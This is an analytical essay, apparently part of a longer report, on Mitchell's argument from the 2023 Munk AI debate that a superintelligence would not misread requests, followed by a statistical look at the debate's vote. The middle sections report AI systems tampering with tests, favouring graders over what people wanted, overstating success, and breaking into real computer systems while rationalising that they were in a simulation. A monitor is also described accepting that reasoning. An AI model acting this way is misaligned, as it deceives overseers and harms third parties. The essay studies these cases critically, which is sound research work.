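They might not realise that they were doing it. Suppose the company in the earlier example compares its two repair systems before putting one in charge of its customers' software. The system that fixes faults has an average rating of 6, and the one that hides them has 9. A manager who trusts the ratings will choose the system that hides faults, and will have evidence for the decision. Mitchell's advice would not help this manager, because it protects people only from flaws they can see.

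The number of organisations making such decisions also matters. Suppose 100 organisations could each hand broad control to a flawed system, and each has a 98% chance of refusing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. One careless organisation need not cause a catastrophe, and the others may be able to stop its machine, but Mitchell would then be relying on their defences rather than on everyone's good sense.

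Müller and Cannon, whose paper is among the most careful defences of a position like hers, still concluded that very capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly.

### What evidence would have to show

Whether a system's understanding of a request determines what it does is a factual question about that system and its training, and many of the obvious tests cannot settle it. If the real repair would earn a rating of 9 and the fake one only 4, a system whose goal is high ratings and a system whose goal is to help will both fix the fault. Years of good behavior in cases like this would not show which one a company had built.

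Researchers need cases where the honest action differs from the rewarded one and the system has reason to believe that nobody will notice. They also need to know whether a good result lasts as systems become more capable. A stronger system may disguise its behaviour in ways the testers cannot detect, or it may recognise a test and behave well only until the test is over. Mitchell's second answer needs different evidence, about how much authority companies and governments actually give to systems they know are unreliable.

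## What have AI systems since 2023 shown about understanding and obeying?

Mitchell's robot vacuum cleaner, which learned to drive backwards, is consistent with both sides of this dispute, and nobody could ask it what its owner wanted. By 2026, language models could explain a request in detail and then work on it for hours, so researchers could examine separately whether a system understood what people wanted and whether it did it.

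### Easy questions

Mitchell's argument assumes that a machine much more capable than people would have at least their everyday good sense. To test how well the most capable models of 2026 handle simple things, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people would find easy. To answer one of them, a model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them.

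The questions came in groups of four close variants, each group built around an original question. The researchers kept an original only if people could answer it without special knowledge and at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Selecting for failure probably makes the models look worse than an ordinary set of easy questions would.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, under which a model had to get all four variants in a group right in each of four runs. The top five met this standard for 85.8% of the groups on average.

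That is better than it may sound. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it has a 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, chance of getting sixteen answers in a row right. The real figure is much higher, so the mistakes must have clustered in a small number of groups. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

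In 2026 the best models could do research-level mathematics but still miscounted mugs. This pattern partly supports a point Mitchell made to Griffiths in 2023. She said people learn how the world works by acting on it from infancy, and that much of this knowledge is "not on Wikipedia" or anywhere else in a language model's training text. She doubted that a system trained passively on language could have the same knowledge.

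AI systems since 2023 give less support to Mitchell's view that general ability and common sense come together. They became highly capable in mathematics and programming while some very basic abilities were still unreliable. She could answer that such uneven machines are not generally intelligent, but a machine able enough to be dangerous could be uneven in the same way.

However, the test provides little evidence about whether models misread requests. A model that miscounts mugs has usually understood that it was asked to count them. Only 16 of the 544 questions concern common sense and basic physics. Another 52 test whether a model can obey strict instructions about format or about what to leave out. These are closer to Mitchell's subject, but all their requirements are explicit, while her climate example depends on an unstated one.

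The best models nearly always understood requests that left nothing unsaid. Given four tries, the top five could also handle every group of questions, so they failed more from using an ability inconsistently than from lacking it. How often a model understands matters, though Mitchell's argument treats understanding as something a machine either has or lacks. An automated system that handles 10,000 requests a day would make 200 mistakes a day if it understood 98% of them.

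### Favouring the grader

A system is reward hacking when it finds a way to score well without doing the job. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews the evidence and was written for MIRI, whose researchers had argued for years that a machine might understand people and not care. MIRI therefore has a stake in the answer, though the review also reports findings that do not fit its argument.

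One of the older examples in the review is a simulated claw that was supposed to pick up a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the human observer's viewpoint, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The system had no knowledge of what the observer wanted and had found a movement that scored well by trial and error, so Mitchell could reasonably attribute this failure to a lack of understanding.

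Her explanation is harder to apply to the coding agents of 2026, which are language models that write and run programs on their own. They often write out their reasoning before they act. Rogero reports that they sometimes cheat on a test after someone has told them not to, and mention that instruction in their reasoning. One OpenAI model in training showed a fairly good understanding of what a check was for when it considered tampering with it, writing in its reasoning: "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

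Mentioning an instruction does not prove that an agent has understood its scope. In one benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit justification, and the benchmark's author thought models often presented an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model that has misunderstood the rules and honestly believes a trick is allowed may write the same justification as one that has learned to produce excuses.

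An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, addresses the cause more directly. The researchers gave o3, an OpenAI model, extra training to instill beliefs about what users and developers preferred and what the automatic grader would reward. They then tested what o3 did when the two conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favored what the grader would reward, and this preference grew during training.

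Of the recent evidence, this experiment is the closest match to the previous section's software-repair company, whose two systems had the same beliefs but chose by different rules. Because the researchers supplied the beliefs themselves, they could rule out the simplest form of misunderstanding, in which a system departs from people's wishes because nobody made those wishes clear. The experiment covered only one model, and beliefs trained into a model may not work like the ones it forms in ordinary use. Still, it is direct evidence against the assumption that a system which knows what people want will give that knowledge priority.

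The problem also affects ordinary users. The AI research organisation Transluce examined records of real coding sessions for agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, and judged nearly 2% of the sessions to be severe cases. The hypothetical repair company's customer also received a false claim of success, although some of the agents may have been wrong about how well their programs worked.

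Figures for cheating on tests need more careful interpretation. The programming software company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts at a coding benchmark by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as finding a known fix rather than working one out. The benchmark's designers did not want this, because they were trying to measure skill. But the same behavior may serve an ordinary user well, since a customer with a broken program would often be happy for a programmer to look up the published fix.

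If a lack of understanding caused most reward hacking, we might expect reward hacking to become steadily rarer as models grew more capable. The studies that Rogero compares show no consistent trend. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Results on the ImpossibleBench benchmark were similar, but there the exception was the Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less.

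The clearest trend is that models' methods of cheating have become more elaborate as their abilities have grown, as one would expect if understanding helps a system with whatever it is trying to do. How often models cheat seems to depend heavily on the test, the difficulty of the task and how each company trained its models.

### Misjudging what is real

Some serious failures in 2026 seemed at first to be plain misunderstandings. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models broke into outside organisations' real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic (2026) described four such incidents, involving four models and seven runs.

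In its first account, in July, the company suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed those targets were part of the simulation. Two months later, it said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about their own beliefs. It now thought the models had tended to disregard or misread the evidence that their surroundings were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

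The company based the second account partly on reruns, in which its researchers restarted a model from some point in the record, changed the evidence it saw, and checked whether its actions changed. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the worst incident, was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when given stronger hints that the setting was real, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence.

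They also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the task history. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but mostly did not do so in the middle of the task.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, did recognise that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise's network. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. The problem here looks more like a mistaken assumption that better information could correct, although the model had done almost nothing to check it.

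These cases count against the idea that a very capable system will fill in the unstated limits of a request as a sensible person would. None of the instructions listed which systems the models could attack. Mitchell could compare this with telling a housekeeper to get rid of the mice without saying that the house should be left intact. The instructions also gave the models false information about where they were, and a person who believed the setting was not real might be less careful too. But most people would become cautious once they saw signs that it was real, and Mythos 5 received many such signs.

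The incidents also make it harder to separate what a system believes from how it chooses. In the repair example, the system that hid the fault had accurate beliefs. But in the worst incident, the model's pursuit of the task seems to have affected its beliefs, since concluding that it was in a simulation allowed it to carry on. Mitchell has always said that goals and intelligence are closely connected, and this is some evidence that they can be. She expected the connection to make a machine's goals more sensible, but here it seems to have made the machine's judgement worse.

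People also reason this way when a conclusion would let them keep something they want. In a milder case that Anthropic mentions, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing during a test that involved running a business, even though it had earlier described the practice as unethical.

These models caused harm by pursuing an ordinary assignment too far. The company found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between copies and no attempt to conceal what the models had done, so it would be a mistake to see them as early versions of the self-preserving machine that Bengio described. The company's evidence about what the models believed is uncertain, because a model's written reasoning may leave out part of what determines its actions, and direct study of the models' internal workings only weakly suggested that some of their statements did not match their internal state.

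### Signs of improvement

Evidence also suggests that models are getting better at keeping to what people want. Anthropic simulated the situation behind the worst incident and tested several models in it. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

The lower figure is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might behave better in a real system, or they might persuade themselves that it is simulated too. A rate of 30% would be far too high for a system with real power, but the drop is large.

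The company also tested for biased reasoning more generally and found that it had declined over successive models, with the two newest showing the least. It never found a single cause of the original problem, but adding more training exercises aimed at good conduct reduced the bias. The company thinks such changes explain much of the improvement.

If so, the improvement is good news about safety but doesn't much support the misunderstanding objection. Mitchell claimed that intelligence itself would prevent a catastrophic misreading. The newer models seem to have improved because people identified a fault and trained against it, which is closer to LeCun's picture of patient engineering. A defender of Mitchell could say that the training worked only because the models could understand the conduct their makers wanted. That is plausible, but safe behavior would then depend on a great deal of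 deliberate work as well as understanding.

Training of this kind can also work in some situations but not others. In an earlier Anthropic experiment that Rogero describes, a model that learned to cheat at its tasks also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a company that tested only the chats would have thought it had solved the problem.

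Serious failures appear to be rare. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models at work and found no others as severe. But most of the records came from settings where a model had no chance to break into anything, so the search is weaker evidence than its size suggests. An earlier search, which concentrated on exercises where models might have had internet access, covered only about 141,000 records.

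### The forecast about pace

All this happened sooner than Mitchell's remarks in Toronto suggested it would. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* includes a table of positions, in which her answer to both machines escaping control and machines displacing people is that AI will be "subhuman for a long time". She told Griffiths that she saw no evidence that AI would soon become capable and autonomous enough to replace people in everything they do.

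Strictly speaking, nobody has refuted that forecast, because she gave no date and AI still could not replace people at everything in December 2026. But if she is taken to mean that progress would be slow, the past three years count against her. In their introduction, Kelly and colleagues list a gold-medal performance in 2025 at the world finals of the leading programming contest for university students. They also list two items from 2026. One is computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a reported Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

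The change in autonomy matters more for this dispute. In 2023 Mitchell could answer the story about GPT-4 and the hired worker by correctly pointing out that a person had guided the model throughout. That reassurance no longer held in the security exercises of 2026, where the runs that went wrong lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, with nobody directing the individual steps.

Some people on the other side expected superhuman intelligence too soon. Tegmark told Griffiths in June 2023 that many people thought it would arrive "in two years, or maybe even next year", but it had not arrived by either date. Bengio was more careful. He said he did not know when it would come and would be worried even if it took twenty years.

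The pace of progress also bears on Mitchell's view that human-level intelligence would require something like an upbringing among people. Developers have built models with very high ability in mathematics and programming without giving them one. Her supporters can reply that the training text is a product of human culture, and that models have plainly learned a lot from it about what people value. But the cheating agents and the security incidents suggest that a model can learn about those values without reliably acting on them.

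### Why a superintelligence could be different

None of these systems outperforms people at all or nearly all intellectual tasks, so none directly tests Mitchell's claim. She could say that each failure comes from a machine that still lacks part of real intelligence. A model that persuades itself that the internet is a simulation is reasoning badly. A wiser machine might notice that it had a motive for reaching that conclusion and check it again.

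This reply would be more convincing if all the failures were errors of judgement. Better reasoning should help a system recognise a real company's computers. Why it would make a system like o3 give less weight to the grader is much less obvious, because o3 could favour the grader without being wrong about anything. If greater ability also removed that preference, without developers training against it, Mitchell would have strong evidence for her view, but nobody has shown that it does.

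Her opponents cannot just extrapolate from the present record either. Developers change their methods after each failure, and the findings on cheating conflict about whether more capable systems do it more or less often. A future system might be trained quite differently, and it might face fewer situations in which cheating works, because companies are learning to write better tests.

More tests on current models will help only up to a point, because tests can fail. Anthropic examined its models before release but did not discover that they were capable of misconduct as serious as the later incidents. One of its automatic monitors reviewed the record of the worst incident afterwards and missed the problem, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A superintelligence would presumably be better at producing persuasive reasoning, true or not.

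## What did the debate's format reward?

The audience in Roy Thomson Hall had none of this later evidence. They had to judge Mitchell's objection from about an hour and a half of talk, most of it about other things.

### The clock

Each debater had six minutes for an opening statement, and the open discussion lasted about 40 minutes, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Video Highlight puts each rebuttal at three minutes. Three successive parts of its rebuttal summary start at 42:17, 45:08 and 47:50 in the recording, which is consistent with that length. The four openings, four rebuttals and discussion add up to about 76 minutes. The Munk Debates podcast version runs for 93 minutes, which leaves a plausible 17 or so for the introductions, voting and closing statements.

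Countdown clocks ran during the openings, rebuttals and closings, and the audience was to applaud when a clock reached zero. A speaker still explaining a point would have had to finish over the applause, which was a reason to choose points that could be made quickly. Video Highlight doesn't mention applause cutting anyone off, however.

Mitchell's objection takes about ten seconds to say at an ordinary speaking pace. A machine smarter than us in every way would know that people who ask it to fix the climate don't want to be killed. That sentence is 24 words long and includes an example.

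The reply takes longer because it has to distinguish knowing from caring, give its own example, and explain how a machine would come to have the wrong goal. It might go like this: "Yes, it would know. But swindlers know what their victims want, and they use that knowledge to rob them. We train these machines by rewarding them, and if we reward the wrong thing, a machine can learn to pursue it, however well it understands us."

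This version of the reply has 46 words and takes less than 20 seconds to say. Tegmark opened the rebuttals, so he had three minutes almost immediately after Mitchell's speech. Time limits alone therefore can't explain why neither he nor Bengio seems to have given the reply clearly. They used their time for other points. In his rebuttal, Tegmark challenged the con side to say how likely superhuman AI was and asked LeCun how he would stop someone from giving an obedient machine the goal of taking over the world.

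### Tegmark's comparisons

Tegmark also used short, familiar comparisons, so any advantage they gave should have helped him too. He described how destructive power had grown from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons. In his closing statement, he asked for humility, reminding the audience that scientists had been badly wrong in both directions, for example about nuclear energy and space travel.

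Tegmark was probably also the speaker who compared the debaters to people sailing towards a waterfall. One worries about what lies ahead, another doubts that there is a waterfall, and a third is confident of finding a solution closer to the edge. Video Highlight names Bengio as the worried sailor and Mitchell as the doubter. The confident one has LeCun's opinion, so Tegmark is the only debater not in the story.

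These comparisons took seconds and required no technical knowledge, so the format did not favour only the con side. But the history of weapons is about power and the waterfall is about caution, so neither bears on whether a machine would misread a request. Mitchell's climate example was the case in dispute.

Von Wendt complained that LeCun and Mitchell relied on rules of thumb, such as the idea that people have always feared new technology. Almost everyone knows these, while newcomers find AI safety arguments hard to follow. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* replied that Tegmark's history of weapons was also a rule of thumb, and that both were weak evidence that prepared listeners for later arguments. Von Wendt answered that Tegmark had not built his case on that history. Von Wendt may be right about the logic, but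 an audience would hear two appeals to history that point in opposite directions.

### "Not zero" and "negligible"

The motion sets no threshold for how likely a catastrophe has to be before AI "poses an existential threat". *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Tegmark as saying, "We’re just arguing that the risk is not zero percent," and LeCun as saying that the risk is "negligible", but both statements could be true.

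LeCun compared the danger to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, according to von Wendt. Among eight billion people, those odds mean an expected loss of 80 lives. The two sides disagreed about how likely the danger was, but the motion did not specify a probability. On Tegmark's reading, even one in 100 million would be enough to carry it, though few people would call that a threat. Even von Wendt wrote that he would see no reason to worry if the odds really were so low. He thought the risk was above 1%, or an expected loss of more than 80 million people.

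Tegmark's reading also moved the burden of proof to LeCun and Mitchell. If any risk above zero counted, they would have had to show that a catastrophe was impossible. Tegmark began his rebuttal by pointing out that most of the audience already considered AI an existential threat, and he asked for extraordinary evidence that it was not. Mitchell put the burden on Tegmark's side, asking for scientific evidence of the threat and saying there was none.

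LeCun said that nobody could disprove the science-fiction scenarios, but that this did not make them likely. Bengio replied that nobody has any evidence of a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn, but that there is clear evidence that machines are becoming more intelligent. The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the teapot image famous in arguing that people who make claims nobody can disprove should supply the evidence.

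Byrnes thought Mitchell's standard was too strict. He imagined astronomers watching a fleet of alien spaceships come closer to Earth each year. Nobody would have a tested model for calculating the probability that the aliens would wipe people out, but it would be absurd to call the danger negligible. Mitchell could answer that the astronomers can see the ships, while her complaint was that nobody had seen comparable evidence of danger from AI. Still, the story shows that a danger can be serious before anyone can measure it.

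The burden of proof affects the misunderstanding objection. If Mitchell had argued only that a superintelligence would be unlikely to misread a request, that would be a good reason to accept LeCun's "negligible", at least for accidents of this kind, but it would not refute Tegmark's "not zero". To refute that, she had to show that such a misreading was impossible, which may be one reason she called the opposing view a fallacy. Tegmark's reading would also have made his side's reply easier, because he would have needed to show only that a machine could understand people and not care about them. LeCun could have accepted this and still considered the danger tiny.

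*Munk Debate on AI* suggests that a better motion might have been that researchers should slow down work on AI capabilities for the sake of humanity, or that they should publish their most advanced models openly. Either would have given the debaters something definite to disagree about. But people can oppose a slowdown for reasons unrelated to the size of the danger, so a vote on it would have been even less informative about Mitchell's objection. A motion that AI has at least a 1% chance of ending humanity this century would have kept the debate on the size of the danger and made everyone argue about the same probability.

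### Five ways of talking past each other

Byrnes, who wrote that all four debaters were brilliant scientists, listed five ways in which they talked past each other:

- LeCun expected people to solve the safety problem and therefore saw no existential threat, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would solve it. Byrnes compared this to fires in cities. To an outsider, fires that spread across a whole city are not much of a problem, because fire departments and building codes prevent them. To a fire chief, they are a serious problem that needs constant attention.
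- All four argued about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it, although the motion mentions neither.
- Both sides made real arguments in a way that also conveyed a mood. Byrnes thought this was probably a good way to win a debate but a bad way to find the truth.
- The debaters kept moving from whether the danger existed to what governments should do about it. Byrnes considers alcoholism a big problem, for example, but does not want Prohibition back.
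- Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracted people from present harms. Byrnes replied that by the same logic climate change distracts from obesity. He also thought the argument assumed that the motion was false, since a 10% chance of extinction would deserve attention whatever it distracted from.

Bengio tried to use their difference over fire prevention against LeCun, telling him that anyone who proposes solutions to a safety problem must believe it exists. This is a fair point against someone who denies any danger, but LeCun could still expect his solution to make the danger negligible.

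Byrnes's strongest complaint about timing was against his own side. He thought Bengio had come close to conceding that AI was worth worrying about only if superhuman machines might arrive within 20 years. This made the debate depend on a forecast, which helped Mitchell because she could point to decades of failed predictions.

The list is one informed listener's analysis, and Byrnes did not measure how long the debaters spent on each subject. Still, Video Highlight's summary of the discussion supports much of it. The speakers discussed misinformation, the regulation of medicines, the Manhattan Project and whether calculators had made people worse at reasoning. They only briefly discussed whether a machine would misinterpret people's goals. Forty minutes split equally among four debaters is ten minutes each, and Griffiths's questions took up some of that time.

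Byrnes kept the confusion between understanding a norm and being motivated by it separate from the five items. He treated it as something he would try to change Mitchell's mind about.

### LeCun as the moderate

Von Wendt had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. He suggested that they did not partly because they agreed about almost everything, while LeCun and Mitchell disagreed about a great deal. Mitchell dismissed the fear of extinction as ungrounded speculation. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible and could be dangerous, but said people would not be foolish enough to build an unsafe version. Next to Mitchell, LeCun may have looked like the moderate, and undecided listeners may have taken his side as a compromise.

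Von Wendt called this idea highly speculative. People could vote only for or against the motion, so nobody can tell whether LeCun or Mitchell persuaded more of them. But the mechanism is plausible. A listener who thought superintelligence was centuries away and another who thought it was coming soon but would be easy to control could both vote against the motion, even though each would think the other badly wrong. The waterfall comparison made this disagreement clear, since one sailor doubts the waterfall exists and another plans to deal with it on arrival.

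Von Wendt concluded that the pro side should also have included a wider range of opinions, and suggested pairing Bengio with someone like Yudkowsky. Two commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Yudkowsky would be a poor choice for such an event, and one of them preferred Stuart Russell, who had debated Mitchell before. *Munk Debate on AI* called for a more united con side, with a second speaker who would join LeCun in arguing that advanced AI could easily be made safe. That would have made the debate clearer, but if von Wendt is right, LeCun would have lost the contrast that made him look moderate.

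Von Wendt also advised people on his side to explain AI safety to the public more often, to answer familiar rules of thumb directly instead of relying on logic, and to stay polite. He thought Mitchell's dismissive tone had helped LeCun but damaged her own reputation. A LessWrong commenter disagreed, writing that most people would see her manner as confidence and like it.

### What other listeners thought

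Von Wendt was surprised by the result and took it for granted that the pro side had much stronger arguments. One LessWrong commenter was equally surprised by that assumption. The commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and accused Tegmark of appealing to authority and reversing the burden of proof. Yet the commenter moved towards Bengio, because the con side had said only things the commenter already believed. When a debate is decided by the swing in votes, a speaker gains nothing by impressing people who already agree.

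On the Effective Altruism Forum, a self-described sceptic about AI doom thought Bengio was the best of the four because he stayed calm and focused on people misusing AI. The sceptic found LeCun better than expected, but thought he might have misled the audience by not saying that his plan for controllable AI was speculative. The sceptic also thought Tegmark hardly responded to his opponents in his rebuttal, and called his repeated requests for probabilities "barely an argument".

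The sceptic counted the misunderstanding objection among Mitchell's good arguments, but thought she seemed a little unprepared and was not good at answering the other side. This is one of the few reactions to the objection itself from someone who did not already reject it. But the sceptic knew the subject well, so the reaction is weak evidence of how the objection sounded to an ordinary ticket holder.

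Scarfe and Foster of MLST agreed strongly with Mitchell that a malevolent or misguided superintelligence was speculation. They found LeCun's statements too broad, and they criticised Bengio for assuming without evidence that machines would want to preserve themselves. Some of their criticism was about whether existing AI was a threat, which is a narrower question than the motion. But their complaint that Tegmark gave no mechanism for extinction is hard to dismiss, and the format explains that omission better than it explains the missing reply to Mitchell. A 46-word reply fits into any rebuttal, while an explanation of how a machine would escape control, gain power and kill everyone has many steps, and opponents can attack each one.

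Byrnes, answering a reader who wanted such scenarios, wrote that debates of this kind were generally terrible for anything of substance and nuance. On stage, he would argue only that people were on course to create something like a new intelligent species, and that nobody had a good way to find out whether it had people's interests at heart. If people asked it, it would probably say yes, and they would not know if it was lying. This argument is short enough for a rebuttal, and it avoids Mitchell's objection because a machine that lies about its intentions has understood the question.

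### Research on staged debates

These judgements are impressions, mostly from people with firm opinions about AI. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) measures what correlates with winning in similar events, using 108 debates that Intelligence Squared, a public debate series, held in the United States between 2006 and 2015. That series also decides the winner by the swing, but people can vote "undecided". Its debaters have seven minutes to open and two to close, with about 30 minutes of discussion in between.

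For each debate, the researchers found the words that most distinguished one side's opening statements from the other's, and used them as markers of each side's prepared points. They also looked for words that one debater introduced during the discussion and an opponent then used at least twice. Winners took up more of these words from their opponents than losers did. Annotators checked a sample of 50 and found that the opponent was challenging the point in 26 cases and supporting it in seven. The other 17 were unclear or did not concern a single idea.

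A statistical model based on these patterns predicted the winner correctly up to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on applause and laughter were correct 60% of the time. Predictions based on how many words and turns each side had were no better than chance, so talking more did not seem to help.

These findings suggest that answering opponents matters, although they show only a correlation and leave many results unexplained. They make the pro side's failure to take up Mitchell's objection look like a mistake that losing teams tend to make. The average turn in the Intelligence Squared debates was about 109 words, including the opening speeches. Turns in the discussion must have been shorter on average, so a 46-word reply would not have been unusual.

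Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, examined 118 debates from the same series and asked whether content mattered as well as style. Some topics may help one side however its speakers present them, as the execution of innocent people may help opponents of the death penalty. A model that used only linguistic features, such as pronouns, emotional words and questions, predicted 66.1% of the winners. When the researchers also let the model infer which topics were strong for each side, it predicted 73.7%, or nine more debates.

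Three people who did not know the results also judged topics from 20 of the debates. On average, they rated 44.4% of the winners' topics as strong and 30.1% of the losers', but they often disagreed. "Strong" here means persuasive, so an unsound argument that audiences like would count. Mitchell's objection may have been strong in this way because it sounds like common sense, but nobody has tested whether it was. Wang and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for other kinds of debate.

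Newer research gives more weight to who is speaking and what listeners already believe. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) used debates that were not staged events of this kind. Its model predicted audience members' responses correctly 61.1% of the time from the speaker's identity alone, compared with 58.1% from the text and 56.1% from the style. In Toronto, both sides had a Turing Award winner, so prestige may have given neither much of an advantage.

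*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) tested AI debaters on people who voted before and after listening. When both sides performed reasonably well, listeners relied more on their own beliefs about the motion than on the debaters' strategies. This is weak evidence, because only three people judged each full debate. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) reanalyzed televised election debates and found that they had at best a modest influence on vote choice. A debate about AI might have more effect, because voters usually know more about the parties than the Toronto audience knew about superintelligence. Even so, a better answer to Mitchell might have changed few votes.

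## What does the audience vote show?

LeCun and Mitchell won because support for the motion fell from 67% at the start to 64% in the final count. The change is small, and serious problems with the closing vote make it hard to tell whether opinion in the hall moved at all.

### From phones to email

In the opening vote, 67% supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Griffiths later called the 92% figure extraordinary and possibly a record for the series, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. The figure was 82% at the previous debate, about the mainstream media, according to *Mainstream Media Slain in Canada* by Matt Taibbi, one of the winning debaters.

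When the voting application failed at the end, Griffiths asked supporters of the motion to raise their hands. Von Wendt counted the hands of the people behind the stage, who are visible in the recording, and got almost a tie. He also thought, from what Griffiths said, that Griffiths could not see a clear majority. This is poor evidence of how the whole hall would have voted, because the people behind the stage were only part of the audience and people voting by a show of hands can see how their neighbours vote.

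According to Video Highlight, the emailed ballot that replaced the failed vote was to go to ticket buyers, so attendees whose tickets someone else had bought may not have received one. Recipients could think about the debate, discuss it and read other people's reactions before voting. Their answers may reflect their settled opinions better than a vote in the hall would have, but the two votes were taken under different conditions.

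Voters may also have understood the question differently in the closing vote, because Griffiths defined "existential threat" only after the opening vote. A voter who first took the phrase to mean only extinction could have moved towards the motion without changing any belief about AI.

### Three points, four or six

Von Wendt at first reported a final result of 61% to 39%, which he had seen when he skipped to the end of the recording. A commenter on his post later wrote that the organisers had updated their page to 64% to 36%. The 61% figure may have come from an early count, but von Wendt did not explain it.

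Munk Debates lists the swing as three points, while Global Nerdy and the commenter gave it as four. Rounding could explain the difference, as the commenter suggested. For example, if support fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, the two figures would round to 67% and 64%, but the fall of 3.8 points would round to four. Given only the rounded percentages, the true fall could be anywhere between two and four points.

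The organisers' results page does not give the number of ballots, and von Wendt wrote that nobody knew how many people had replied. The missing count matters more than the missing decimal places, because a three-point change means less in a small vote than in a large one.

### Could it be chance?

If each vote were a random sample from a large population whose opinion never changed, the two results would still differ a little by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For two samples of *n* people, with shares p₁ and p₂ in favour, it is √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]. With 1,000 people in each sample, the standard error is 2.1 points, so a fall of three points is about 1.4 standard errors.

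| Ballots in each vote | Standard error | Three-point fall, in standard errors | Chance of a change at least this large, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.9 points | 0.8 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 points | 1.4 | 16% |
| 2,500 | 1.3 points | 2.2 | 3% |

Researchers usually treat a result as more than luck only if luck alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. The Toronto result would meet that standard with 2,500 ballots but not with 1,000. Von Wendt's figure of 61% would meet it easily even with 1,000, since a fall of six points is 2.8 standard errors.

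The two votes were not independent samples, because many of the same people presumably voted twice. If so, the number who switched in each direction matters. Suppose 1,000 people voted both times, and 40 moved against the motion while 10 moved towards it. Support falls by three points, and chance is a very unlikely explanation, as it would be for 40 heads in 50 coin tosses. If 230 people moved against the motion and 200 towards it, support also falls by three points, but chance could easily explain the difference.

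The Soho Forum, another debate series, rejects the ballots of people who vote only once. In a *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, Epstein explains that people can also cheat by first voting for the side they disagree with and then voting sincerely. Partly for this reason, he regards any margin under five points as a dead heat. By that standard, the Toronto debate was a draw, as Griffiths had provisionally declared.

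### Who sent the ballot back?

More ballots would not remove the bias caused by who chose to reply. Suppose that 670 of 1,000 people support the motion, 330 oppose it, and nobody changes their mind. If 50% of the supporters and 57% of the opponents return the email, the organisers receive 335 votes for the motion and 188 against, and announce that support has fallen from 67% to 64%.

Opponents might well have been slightly more eager to reply, since they had started in a clear minority and those who thought their side had done well may have wanted it to win. But different reply rates could also have hidden a bigger loss for Tegmark and Bengio. If support in the hall had dropped to 61%, and 57% of supporters but only 50% of opponents had replied, the result would again have been 64%.

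### A majority has more to lose

A week after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) announced on its website that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. This confuses the net change with the share of people who switched. If everybody voted twice, at least 3% of the audience switched, and the share was exactly 3% only if all of them moved against the motion. As many as 69% could have switched, because support would also have ended at 64% if 36% of the audience had abandoned the motion and the 33% who had opposed it had all come to support it.

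On the Effective Altruism Forum, Wiblin pointed out that when an audience starts two to one in favour of a motion, the opponents have twice as many people to convert as the supporters do. If 10% of each side switch, the majority shrinks even though both teams were equally persuasive. In Toronto, the pro side would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, leaving it with 63.6%, which rounds to the published 64%.

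The vote could have shifted without anyone being persuaded. One LessWrong commenter suggested that the least decided voters may have chosen almost at random. If a fifth of the people on each side had tossed a coin the second time, half of them would have switched, which again gives 10% on each side and a result of 63.6%. To win, Tegmark and Bengio had to convert opponents at more than twice the rate at which they lost supporters.

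This could explain a small fall but hardly the near tie that von Wendt saw behind the stage. Someone pointed out in reply to Wiblin that equal rates of switching produce a tie only if half of each side changes its mind.

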